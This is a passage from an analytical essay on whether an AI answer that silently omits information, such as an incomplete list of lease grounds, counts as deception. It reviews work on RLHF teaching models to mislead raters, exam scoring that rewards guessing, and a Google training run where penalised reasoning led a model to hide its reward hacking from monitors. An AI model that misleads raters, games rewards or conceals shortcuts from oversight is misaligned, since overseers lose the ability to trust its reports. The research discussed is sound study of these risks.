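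The lease answer would do very well on this measure. Suppose the tenant knew of five grounds and expected no others. If each of the twelve grounds counts as one fact, the tenant has seven wrong before reading the answer and three wrong afterwards, for a score of −4. Adding "the list is complete" as a thirteenth fact, which the tenant gets wrong only after reading, raises the score to just −3. The nine correct grounds outweigh the false impression of completeness. Tarsney's definition avoids this because it applies to each question separately.

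Simulated listeners may also react differently from people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) collected 1,173 belief updates from 391 people who read short arguments on three topics, and found that models struggled to simulate those updates. The topics were matters of opinion, so models may do better at predicting what a tenant would conclude from a list. Studies with real users can be hard to interpret too. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) measured how far people's beliefs moved toward or away from the AI's position. Such a shift could mean that the AI misled people or informed them, depending on whether the AI was right.

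Researchers can avoid estimating beliefs by comparing the text with a fixed set of facts. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave models three favourable and three unfavourable facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. The models wrote one neutral summary and another for an institution that wanted people to say yes. Across 160 scenarios and 12 model configurations, the institution's goal had little effect on which facts the models included and a much larger effect on the wording. The largest shift towards favourable facts was 0.03, on a scale where dropping one unfavourable fact would be a shift of 0.33.

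This method detects omissions directly, but only when they favour one side. A summary that left out one favourable and one unfavourable fact would score zero, and a length limit that cut facts regardless of their content would produce no consistent shift. The method suits Giannouris and colleagues' purpose, since they were looking for the influence of a goal, but it cannot show whether an accidental omission misled a reader.

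### Whether the view counts mistakes as deception

Any convincing mistake can mislead a reader, so the effect-based definition seems to fail the error condition. Thormann makes this objection to Tarsney with the cases of Mary's phone and the seahorse emoji. The selected-function test could classify both as errors, but Tarsney's definition can't. In the phone case, John would have believed it was Monday if he had seen the correct date, and Mary moved him away from that belief. Under Tarsney's definition, it makes no difference that she believed it was Tuesday.

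Thormann takes the error condition to require that a definition of deception exclude *most* typical errors. The effect-based view does badly by that standard because it excludes only errors that readers don't believe or that leave them no worse off.

Even researchers who set intention aside often add a condition to exclude errors. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on everyday tasks such as returning a purchase, and compared the models' reports to the user with records of what had happened. They assess only observable reporting, but they count an omission as concealment only if the model already had the information and the report either implied that it was complete or otherwise called for that information. They also track when the model received each piece of information, so a result it saw only after reporting cannot count against the report. Under these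 rules, version 4 would be concealment and versions 2 and 3 would not.

A defender of Tarsney can reply that the definition is for AI, so Mary's case is irrelevant. For the seahorse emoji case, which does involve an AI, the better reply is that Tarsney defines deceptive *statements*, as Thormann acknowledges, and a statement can be deceptive without anyone having deceived. People call packaging or a calm sea deceptive in this sense. The model's answer about the emoji would then be deceptive even though it was an honest mistake.

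This reply answers the objection, but if "deceptive" no longer implies that anyone deceived, it means little more than "misleading", and all sides already agree that the lease answer misleads. Tarsney more or less accepts this, describing deception as a form of "misleadingness". Using the stronger word adds a proposal that developers and regulators should treat misleading answers as seriously as deliberate deception.

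Whether an answer cut short by a length limit and one from a model that withholds information should both count as deception depends partly on whether the two problems have the same remedy. A notice protects the tenant in every version, and someone adding it from outside doesn't need to know what caused the gap. But a developer who wants to prevent the next incomplete answer needs to know whether to raise the length limit or retrain the model. Shkolnikov therefore regards broad behavioural definitions as useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model misled someone.

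Tarsney also relies on this distinction. He describes hallucination as a problem of capability, which should shrink as models improve, and deception as a problem of alignment, which may get worse. But a convincing hallucination is deceptive by his definition. Tarsney could assign an incomplete answer to one problem or the other only by considering its cause, which his definition leaves out.

### Whether every answer would deceive

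No answer contains the whole truth. Even a list of all twelve grounds would leave out notice periods, court procedures and exceptions. The computer scientist András Kornai argues in *Deception by default* that nobody can formulate a ban on lies of omission, because the number of relevant facts is always infinite. A recipe cannot tell the cook to check for everything, such as radioactive ingredients, so every recipe would be deceptive if leaving out something relevant were enough for deception.

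Chisholm and Feehan's definition has a serious problem. Every answer allows its reader to remain ignorant of countless truths, so every answer counts as deception unless something limits what "allow" covers. Removing the part of the definition about ignorance, as Mahon would, solves most of the problem.

Tarsney's definition already requires beliefs to change, and Kornai's own account of communication helps to explain when omissions change them. Readers fill gaps with *defaults*, assumptions about what is normally the case. One company's video showed its truck moving along a highway but never stated that the truck was driving under its own power. Viewers assumed that it was, because trucks normally are, but it was rolling downhill. The video misled them because the default was false in that case. The cook assumes that food isn't radioactive, which is true, so leaving this out of the recipe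 does no harm. Likewise, a tenant who asks only for grounds won't conclude from the list that there are no notice periods. So an answer can leave out infinitely many facts and still create few false impressions.

But an answer can easily mislead about something nobody had in mind. Abdulhai and colleagues imagine a seller who truthfully mentions that a house has many bathrooms, leading the buyer to wrongly infer that it has many bedrooms. By Tarsney's definition, the remark is informative about bathrooms but deceptive about bedrooms if most buyers would make the same inference. Abdulhai and colleagues left such cases out of their experiments because people would find them hard to judge reliably.

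A workable rule would therefore have to specify which questions count. The tenant in the lease example settled this by asking for *every* ground, which made completeness part of the question.

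## The view that the fault is carelessness and not deception

On the fourth view, an unintended omission in an AI answer misleads the reader without deceiving anyone, and somebody is at fault only if the omission was avoidable. Similarly, a pharmacist who fills a bottle with the wrong pills by mistake has not deceived the customer, but the customer has a fair complaint if a glance at the label would have prevented it. Courts have a comparable category, negligent misrepresentation.

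### Negligent falsehoods

The most detailed standard of this kind applies to false statements. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed that AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that an AI system of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

They considered two alternatives. A rule against harmful falsehoods would require someone to trace each statement's consequences, which is slow and expensive. A rule that systems may state only what they believe would require a way to find out what they believe, and could reward a system for coming to believe convenient falsehoods. It could also miss cases where different people or programs hold different pieces of the information. Suppose a company's spokesperson tells the public something she believes but other staff know is false. Arguably the company has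 lied even though she hasn't. Version 2 of the lease example can have the same structure, if the trimming software has a record of the cut and the model that answers the tenant doesn't.

Whether a falsehood is negligent depends on what information the system had or could easily have looked up, how well AI systems of the time understand the topic, and how high the standards of evidence are in that field. It does not depend on why the system made the statement. If a developer should have given the system some information and didn't, Evans and colleagues suggest holding the developer responsible as if the system had "knowingly" made the false statement, which would prevent a company from escaping blame by keeping its model uninformed.

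Evaluators could decide what a system should have recognised by comparing it with others that do the same job. An AI hat seller might claim that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light when they block only one kind. That claim is negligent if nearly all other AI sellers would describe the hats more accurately or admit not knowing. Evans and colleagues don't want to judge each system by its own abilities, because that would reward companies for using weak systems.

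The comparison fails if every system in a market has the same flaw. If no assistant mentioned missing pages, silence about them would look normal. Evaluators could then build their own benchmark systems and have them score each statement's accuracy from 0 to 1. A statement would be negligent if both the benchmark systems and evaluators who had all the facts scored it below a set threshold. The evaluators' low score would show that the statement was probably false, and the benchmark systems' low score would show that an AI system could have recognised this.

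### From false statements to missing ones

The lease answer contains no false statement, so the standard as written does not cover it. Evans and colleagues deliberately limited the standard to falsehoods. They would also like AI systems to avoid misleading people with true statements and to be open about the limits of their knowledge, but they thought those aims too vague to enforce. Their narrower standard would almost never require a system to disclose anything in particular.

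One way to extend it is through Evans and colleagues' treatment of ambiguity. They would score each reading of a statement separately and weight each score by how likely a listener is to adopt that reading. For example, "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest by volume. Suppose nine tenants in ten would take the assistant's list to mean "these are all the grounds", which scores 0, and the tenth would take it to mean "these are some of the grounds", which scores 1. The list would then score 0.1. If a notice reversed those proportions, the same list of nine grounds would score 0.9.

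Another way is to write a rule for omissions directly. On such a rule, an omission would be negligent if:

1. the reader asked for the missing content, or would reasonably expect the answer to include it;
2. the answer was unacceptably likely to be incomplete;
3. the system could have detected this from information it had or could easily have obtained; and
4. nothing warned the reader.

The fourth condition makes this a duty to warn rather than to supply the content. An assistant could still decline to list the grounds, but it couldn't present a partial list as complete.

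The second condition guards against too many warnings. Evans and colleagues worry that AI systems might add caveats to every statement, which people would ignore as they ignore terms of service. They expect users to prefer systems that add fewer caveats. A tenant who saw "this list may not be complete" under every list, including complete ones, would soon stop reading it.

### What makes a gap avoidable

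A gap is avoidable in this sense if some part of the system has a sign of it, and that sign can reach something still able to warn the reader at a reasonable cost. This separates some unintended omissions from others, even within a single version of the lease example:

| | Sign of the gap | Careless to give no warning? |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1:** cut off | The stop flag, which the application receives | Yes |
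| **Version 2:** software trimmed the document | The software's own record of the cut | Yes |
| **Version 2:** the tenant's file already lacked the pages | None, unless the remaining text shows it | Only if the text shows it |
| **Version 3:** new law, with web search | Any page about the new law that a search would find | Yes, if an ordinary search would find one |
| **Version 3:** new law, without web search | The model's cutoff date | Depends on how likely the law was to change |
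| **Version 4:** withheld | The three grounds themselves | Yes |

If the stop flag in version 1 had wrongly marked the answer as finished, as one developer said happened with GPT-5, the application's developer would have had good reason to rely on it and would not be at fault, though the provider that issued the flag might be.

Retrieval systems give a weaker sign. The software records that it passed on ten chunks out of several hundred, but not whether the others mattered. That record would still support a notice such as "I searched extracts of this document and did not read all of it". If the tenant uploaded a scan without its last pages, the only sign might be a contents page listing a chapter that isn't there. Researchers have tested how well models notice missing text.

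Nobody could expect the model in version 3 to list grounds from a law that did not exist during its training. The missing notice is harder to excuse. Suppose one tenancy statute in ten gains a ground each year, and the model is a year past its cutoff. A list that was complete at the cutoff is then 90% likely to be complete now. Evans and colleagues argue that even a statement more than 50% likely to be true can be unacceptable if it suggests far more confidence than it deserves. They also note that users may want a stricter standard for legal information than for television recommendations. A one-in-ten chance of error could matter a great deal to someone signing a lease.

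The standard handles version 4 less well. The answer fails because the gap was easy to avoid, but the standard does not take reasons into account, so it treats deliberate withholding the same as an ignored stop flag. Someone who holds the fourth view needs another definition to explain why version 4 is worse. For false statements, Evans and colleagues offer one that is close to the functional definition of deception. They call a falsehood a "lie" if a process has strongly selected it for the speaker's benefit, with little pressure towards truth. They proposed the negligence standard partly because it would catch such lies without anyone having to prove that this selection had occurred.

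### Careless speech and bullshit

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, describe a wider problem they call *careless speech*, in which language models produce answers that are plausible, helpful and confident but contain factual inaccuracies, misleading references and biased information. They warn that many subtle mistruths can add up, gradually degrading what people know and making it more uniform.

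The lease answer sounds plausible and confident but has none of those three defects, so the term "careless speech" fits it poorly. The worry about accumulation still applies. If thousands of tenants received the same nine grounds and repeated them online, others looking up the law would start to find nine grounds too.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word *bullshit* for talk that is indifferent to the truth. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that chatbots are in an important way indifferent to whether their outputs are true, and that "bullshit" therefore describes their falsehoods better than "hallucination". Bullshit in Frankfurt's sense can be true, so a list of nine correct grounds could count as bullshit if nothing in the process that produced it depended on whether there were more.

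But bullshit doesn't fit neatly under "carelessness and not deception". According to a passage from Frankfurt quoted on Language Log, bullshitters may not intend to deceive anyone about the facts, but they necessarily try to deceive people about what they are up to. A student who fills an exam answer with impressive phrases wants the examiner to think that the student is trying to answer the question. A model with no aims can't attempt this, although a company that gave its assistant the manner of a careful researcher might be attempting it. The fourth view therefore needs a weaker notion of bullshit that requires only indifference to the truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish two ways in which a model could be a bullshitter, and claim only that models clearly meet at least one.

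In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure indifference to the truth with a score called the Bullshit Index. A speaker who doesn't care about the truth will make much the same claims whatever they believe, so a weak link between beliefs and claims is a sign of indifference. They also sorted bullshit into empty rhetoric, paltering, weasel words and unverified claims. They tested models on two existing sets of questions, about shopping and political neutrality, and on 2,400 new scenarios involving 100 AI assistants.

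Liang and colleagues found that training models on people's ratings of their answers made the bullshit significantly worse. Prompting models to reason step by step increased empty rhetoric and paltering in particular. In political contexts, weasel words were the most common form. If a model said "This is the complete list" without grounds, that would be an unverified claim. Giving the list of nine without that claim is closer to paltering, since it misleads with true statements, but in the usual examples of paltering the speaker chose those statements for their effect.

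None of the four forms covers failing to mention a gap, but researchers could measure indifference to completeness in a similar way. They could compare how often a model warns readers that a list may be incomplete when its input shows signs of missing text with how often it does so when the input is complete. A model that added the warning to 30% of its lists in both cases would be indifferent to completeness.

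### How often models guess

Whether a gap in a model's knowledge was avoidable depends partly on whether models of the time can recognise such gaps. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, has a benchmark for this called AA-Omniscience. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, models answer difficult factual questions without search or other tools. The instructions tell them to answer only if confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. Another model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

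$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{partially correct} + \text{incorrect} + \text{not attempted}}$$

In other words, it is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model failed to answer correctly.

The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Argon answered about 48% of the questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 2% of the set. It declined to answer or gave a partial answer to nearly all the rest.

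Under Evans and colleagues' comparative test, this suggests that many of Astra's wrong guesses were avoidable, since another model of the same period rarely guessed wrongly when it didn't have the answer. It also counts against the claim that language models are inherently indifferent to truth, because Argon is clearly more likely to answer when it is likely to be right. The figures vary with the questions, though. Argon's rate was 15% on an earlier set in September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

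The benchmark measures wrong answers, not omissions. Each question has one short answer, such as a date or a name, so there is no list to leave unfinished. Partially correct answers count in the denominator but not the numerator, so a model that gave incomplete answers instead of wrong ones would get a lower rate. The instruction to abstain also matters, because a tenant asking about a lease is unlikely to give one.

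Artificial Analysis reports one result closer to the lease example. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about computer code, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. To show that these omissions were careless, one would also need to know whether the model could have detected them and whether it warned the reader.

### Who has the duty to take care

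Carelessness seems to require an agent as much as deception does. A pharmacist who fails to check a label is careless because pharmacists have a duty to check labels and are able to do it. A leaking pipe that washes the ink off a label isn't careless, because it has no such duty or ability. According to this objection, if a model can't deceive because it has no intentions, it can't be careless either, because it has no duties.

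The usual reply is that the duty falls on the people and companies who build and deploy the system. Evans and colleagues would hold developers responsible for building a system that doesn't reliably aim at the truth, and its *principals* (those it acts for) responsible for making it less truthful. Where both contributed, responsibility would depend on whose failure mattered more and on any agreement between them. If an outside source that seemed reliable misled the system, probably nobody was negligent. Wachter and colleagues also place the duty on providers, and want the law to impose it.

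According to a summary by the University of Oxford (2024), the duty would require providers to be open about their training data and their models' limitations, explain how they adjust their models, and build fact checking and confidence scores into the outputs. Most of this would do little for the tenant. A fact checker would approve all nine grounds, and each could have a confidence score of 99%, even though three other grounds were missing from the list. To help the tenant, a score would have to measure whether the list was complete.

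On this reply, "the assistant was careless" is shorthand for a claim about people. Someone could defend "the assistant deceived me" in the same way if a company had used the assistant to mislead its customers. But carelessness is easier to prove than deception. Under the intentional definition, it was unclear whether the developer who skipped the truncation notice to save an afternoon's work had deceived anyone. On the fourth view, this developer was careless because they had the stop flag and could have shown readers a warning.

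The fourth view also implies that some tenants have nobody to blame. If a tenant's own scan lacked the last pages and nothing in the remaining text indicated that any were missing, the answer misled the tenant, but neither the model's developer nor the company that deployed it did anything wrong.

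## Whether training rewards silence about gaps

On the functional view, an assistant that leaves out a warning deceives the tenant only if training favoured the silence because it misled people. Whether training does that is a factual question, and it is easy to confuse three possible findings:

- Training leaves gaps. Models give incomplete answers without a warning because nothing in training taught them to do otherwise.
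- Training makes warnings rarer. A model admits gaps less often after some stage of training than it did before.
- Training makes warnings rarer because unmarked gaps fool people. Silence scored well because raters took incomplete answers for complete ones.

Only the last of these would make the silence deceptive, since raters might also mark warnings down just for being tedious.

### How ratings could favour silence

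Developers train most chat assistants partly on people's opinions of their answers. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, and it usually has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a question.
2. People compare the answers or score them.
3. Developers use those judgments to train a *reward model*, a program that predicts how much people will like an answer.
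4. The training software adjusts the language model so that it produces more of the kinds of answers the reward model scores highly.

Suppose raters judge lists like the one in version 2 of the lease example, one at a time and without seeing the statute. With invented numbers, a complete list is worth 10 points to them. A list with nine of the twelve grounds is worth 6 without a warning that it is incomplete and 7 with one, since a reader who sees the warning knows to look further. A rater who sees a list without a warning has to guess whether it is complete. If the rater thinks the chance that it is complete is *c*, the list looks worth 10*c* + 6(1 − *c*) points, which is more than 7 whenever *c* is above one quarter. A rater who thinks four in five such lists are complete would give the incomplete list 9.2 points without a warning and 7 with one.

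If the same rater had the full statute, they would give the silent answer 6 points and the honest one still 7. So the silent answer scores higher only because the rater has a false belief, which is what the functional view requires. Yet the rater judged in good faith, and the developer only wanted answers that people find useful.

The effect might be weaker when raters compare two answers, because a warning in one could make them doubt the other.

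### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved a general result about raters with limited information. In their model, the AI system has full information about what happened, while the rater sees only some of it and forms a belief about the rest. Let *G*(*s*) be the true worth of a course of events *s*, and let *o*(*s*) be the part the rater sees. The worth of *s* in the rater's eyes is then the average worth of everything the rater thinks might have happened:

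$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid o(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

Here *B* is the rater's belief. Ordinary RLHF treats the rater's judgments as if they rested on full information, so it favours whatever policy has the highest average *G*<sub>obs</sub>, even if another has a higher average *G*. The rater overestimates an outcome when *G*<sub>obs</sub> is above *G* and underestimates it when *G*<sub>obs</sub> is below. Lang and colleagues define two ways for a policy to go wrong, each relative to a policy that really is best:

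- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy looks better to the rater, and the rater overestimates it by more on average.
- *Overjustification*: the rater underestimates the policy by less on average, but its true worth is lower.

Lang and colleagues' theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. Under that assumption, a policy that is best by the ratings but not in truth must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, when compared with a policy that is best in truth but not by the ratings. Neither definition mentions intention. Lang and colleagues based their definition of deceptive inflation on Park and colleagues' definition of deception.

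One of their examples turns on how a rater interprets silence. An assistant has installed the programming language Python and can now try to install NumPy, an add-on. The attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 5 points and failure costs 1. By default, the log records only errors, so a successful installation leaves no trace, and neither does skipping the installation. The assistant can also ask for a long, detailed log, which proves that the installation worked but costs the user 1 point in annoyance. The table gives the average value of each policy, both in truth and in the eyes of two raters:

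| | True value | Rater who takes silence as success 90% of the time | Rater who takes silence as success 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skip NumPy** | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| **Try it, with the default log** | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| **Try it, with the long log** | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The best policy is to try the installation with the default log, but neither rater's feedback leads to it. The trusting rater rewards the assistant for doing nothing, because a silent log looks like success and an attempt risks a visible error. The suspicious rater rewards the long log, which is overjustification. In the tenant's case, a rater who distrusted every short list might teach an assistant to paste the whole statute.

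In Lang and colleagues' computer experiments with a simulated rater, RLHF produced these two choices. When they gave the learning software an exact description of the rater's beliefs, the result was the default log both times. Nobody has such a description for a real rater. Even with one, the feedback in a second example, about an assistant that can suppress error messages, could fit several incompatible goals.

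Lang and colleagues also give an example in which the favoured policy hides bad luck that it did not cause. Version 2 is similar, because the missing pages are bad luck for the model and a warning would reveal it. But a model can't hide bad luck it has no information about, and a model that receives nine grounds on nine tidy pages may have no information that any pages are missing.

The theorem does not show that real raters are fooled this way. If a rater knew the assistant's policy and reasoned perfectly, the apparent and true values would be equal, because the rater would take silence from an assistant that always skips NumPy to mean that NumPy is missing. The model also leaves out cases where the AI tells the rater how things went, such as by including a warning in its answer. The result identifies a danger in training on ratings, but only experiments can show how often it occurs.

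### An experiment on misleading raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment. It tested whether RLHF could make models more convincing without making them more accurate, even if no developer wanted that. The experiment used two small open models, now several generations old. One answered two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (some 12 pages) and argued for its choice, and the other wrote short programs.

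For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. The general one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of answers, and the task-specific one on people's judgments of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how people check code. They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge 250 outputs from each model before and after training, without telling them which was which. Readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

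| | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions, general reward** | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| **Questions, task-specific reward** | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| **Programs** | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of these setups. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward and uses the result as an example of a sudden change in a model's behaviour.

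The trained model supported wrong answers with passages picked from the text, leaving out evidence against them. It also invented evidence and made its arguments more consistent. Its programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on simple tests, which the faulty programs now tended to pass.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on true correctness instead of imitations of human judgment. These models were more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. Since the training method was the same and the reward was different, this suggests that the other models became more misleading because their reward reproduced flaws in human judgment.

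However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later reviewed the code and reported major bugs. They think these bugs made the training setup unrealistic and very easy to exploit, and may account for a large part of the findings. When they corrected the bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still regard it as clearly true in theory that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. But the percentages in the table are now weak evidence of how strong that incentive is, and being quoted in later papers, such as *The Policy Cliff*, does not strengthen them.

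Even if the numbers were sound, they would concern wrong answers, not incomplete ones. The readers had the whole passage but lacked time, whereas a rater in the tenant's case might never see the missing pages. That rater would probably be easier to fool, but Wen and colleagues did not test this.

Other work from 2025 supports parts of the mechanism. Liang and colleagues' *Machine Bullshit* found more misleading language after training on ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* concludes from earlier research that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this preference. That would make warnings rarer, but it is unclear whether raters are fooled by confident answers or simply like direct prose.

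### Exams that give no credit for admitting ignorance

Training can also discourage admissions of ignorance even when the grader has the right answer and is not fooled. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is 30% sure of an answer can expect 0.3 points from guessing and none from "I don't know". Under this scoring, admitting ignorance is never the best strategy, however unsure the student is.

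Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide might rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing an invented fact. A developer who trains a model to do well on such tests therefore teaches it to guess. Adding a search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing can still raise the model's score whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

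Their remedy is to state a penalty for wrong answers in the test's instructions. If a test asks for answers only above a confidence level *t*, a wrong answer should lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At 90% confidence the penalty is 9 points, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right would lose 6 points on average, and "I don't know" would be the better reply.

Rewards in training explain some of models' silence about gaps in their knowledge. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. The gaps themselves can arise without any reward for ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays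 wrong.

The argument fits the lease answer less well. A strict examiner with a key of twelve grounds would give the list of nine no points, with or without a warning. The model would therefore gain nothing by dropping the warning, although it might gain by inventing three more grounds. Kalai and colleagues also count omitting doubtful details as a way to express uncertainty, which the exams discourage. Their argument therefore gives at least as much reason to expect too many grounds as too few. It could explain a missing warning if a model that had learned never to admit ignorance in exams carried the habit over to lists, but they did not test that.

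More importantly for the functional view, the examiner in this argument already knows the right answer. Guessing scores higher because of the scoring rule, and it would score just as high if everyone could see that the model was guessing. If this rule is why the model leaves out warnings, its silence misleads tenants without having the function of misleading them.

The incentive is also not universal. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which RLHF and related methods reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions. Some prominent rankings now reward caution too. In September 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' general index of model ability, against 30 for Google's previous large model. Google attributed the gain partly to fewer hallucinations.

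### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026, Google described a case in which training unintentionally produced silence. The company's models write out their reasoning before they answer, and its developers sometimes penalise *reward hacking*, which means getting a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. A typical example is a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. Dragan and Popa (2026) explained in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning.

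To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the reasoning contained terms related to hacking, fell by 61% during training. But the model did not take fewer shortcuts. Features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

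If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. A developer who watched only the reasoning would have seen an apparent improvement, because the shortcuts mentioned there would have fallen from about 89 to about 80.

In a similar run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, rather than the model just becoming terser with practice. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

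The accident shows that developers can unintentionally train a model to make fewer admissions without fixing what it was admitting to. The same could happen to warnings about missing pages. If raters mark down responses that say "I received only part of this document", the model may learn to leave that sentence out, while the software continues to trim documents.

It is less clear whether the silence in Google's run had the function of misleading. The grader may have penalised the words themselves, in which case the model would have gained by avoiding them even if the grader had full information about the shortcut, much as it might learn to avoid swearing. Or the grader may have used the words to work out whether the model had taken a shortcut, so that silence helped the model by causing the grader to miss it. On the selected-function test, only the second kind of silence is deceptive. The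 published figures are consistent with both explanations. Google could test between them by giving the grader information about the model's undisclosed shortcuts some other way and checking whether it penalised them as heavily as the ones the model disclosed.

This case also differs from the lease example in two ways. The model left shortcuts out of its reasoning, rather than a warning out of an answer to a customer. It had also taken the shortcuts itself, so it had something to report, while in versions 2 and 3 the model may have no sign that anything is missing.

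### What the evidence supports for each kind of gap

The evidence differs for the three causes of unintended omissions:

| | Does training leave gaps? | Does it make warnings rarer? | Does it do so because gaps fool people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truncation** | Yes | It can't affect a warning after the cut | No evidence |
| **Context limits** | Yes | Plausible, but not measured directly | Possible in theory, with weak experimental support |
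| **Knowledge gaps** | Yes | Probably, where scoring gives no credit for admitting ignorance | Not shown, since exam scoring has this effect without fooling anyone |

When a length limit cuts off a response, the model has already stopped writing, so its training can't explain the missing warning. Ratings could still matter if a company used them to set its length limits or decide whether to show a notice, but none of these studies examines such a company.

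Lang and colleagues' theorem applies most naturally to context limits, because a rater who sees only the answer can't tell which pages the model never received. But it applies only if the model has some sign of the gap and raters place too much trust in answers that don't mention one. Wen and colleagues' comparison with training on true correctness comes closest to experimental support, but bugs in their code cast doubt on it. Google's accident supports only the weaker claim that penalising admissions makes them rarer.

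The case that training discourages warnings is strongest for knowledge gaps. The best explanation there is a scoring rule that would have the same effect even if the examiner were perfectly informed. Some raters may also reward confident answers about recent law because they assume the answers are current, but the argument about exam scoring gives no evidence of that.

Researchers could test the claim about fooled raters by training two copies of one model on questions about documents with missing pages. Raters for the first copy would see the full document, while raters for the second would see only the answer. If warnings about missing pages became rarer only in the second copy, the raters' ignorance would be the likely cause, and the silence would count as deception on the functional view. If warnings became equally rare in both copies, raters probably just dislike reading them.

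## Whether an unchosen omission can be told from a chosen one

Since the answer reads the same in all four versions of the lease example, the intentional definition is useful only if someone can find out why the three grounds are missing. A developer can often identify versions 1 and 2 easily, because the stop flag shows that the answer was cut off and the software's records can show which pages it sent. The cause is harder to identify when a model received the whole statute, finished its answer normally and still listed only nine grounds, because it may have either withheld the other three or overlooked them.

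### How well models notice missing text

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 14 language models could identify the lines missing from a text when given both the original and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed. The 4,302 test cases used poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, and averaged about 5,000 tokens each. The score, F1, combines the share of missing lines a model found with the share of its listed lines that were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, averaged 71.2 out of 100, and no model scored above 40 on the code. A simple program that compares the two texts line by line would answer every case correctly.

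Models were far better at spotting added lines than deleted ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted foreign lines instead of deleting lines, the three models they tried scored close to 99.5 on the poems and at least 86 on the code. Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws on particular tokens elsewhere in its input, because a deleted line leaves no token to draw on. Marking each gap with the words "missing line" raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score from 66.9 to 83.3, which fits this explanation, although a marker also shows the model where to look.

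Newer results are mixed. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reports a rerun with a later model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored almost 99 on the poems and 100 on the number sequences. After a poor first run, the researchers got these scores by splitting the work into chunks and checking the output, so the scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. On the code, the model scored 23 or 45, depending on the prompt. With the lower-scoring prompt, it found 93% of the missing lines but listed 26 lines per case on average, when fewer than four were missing.

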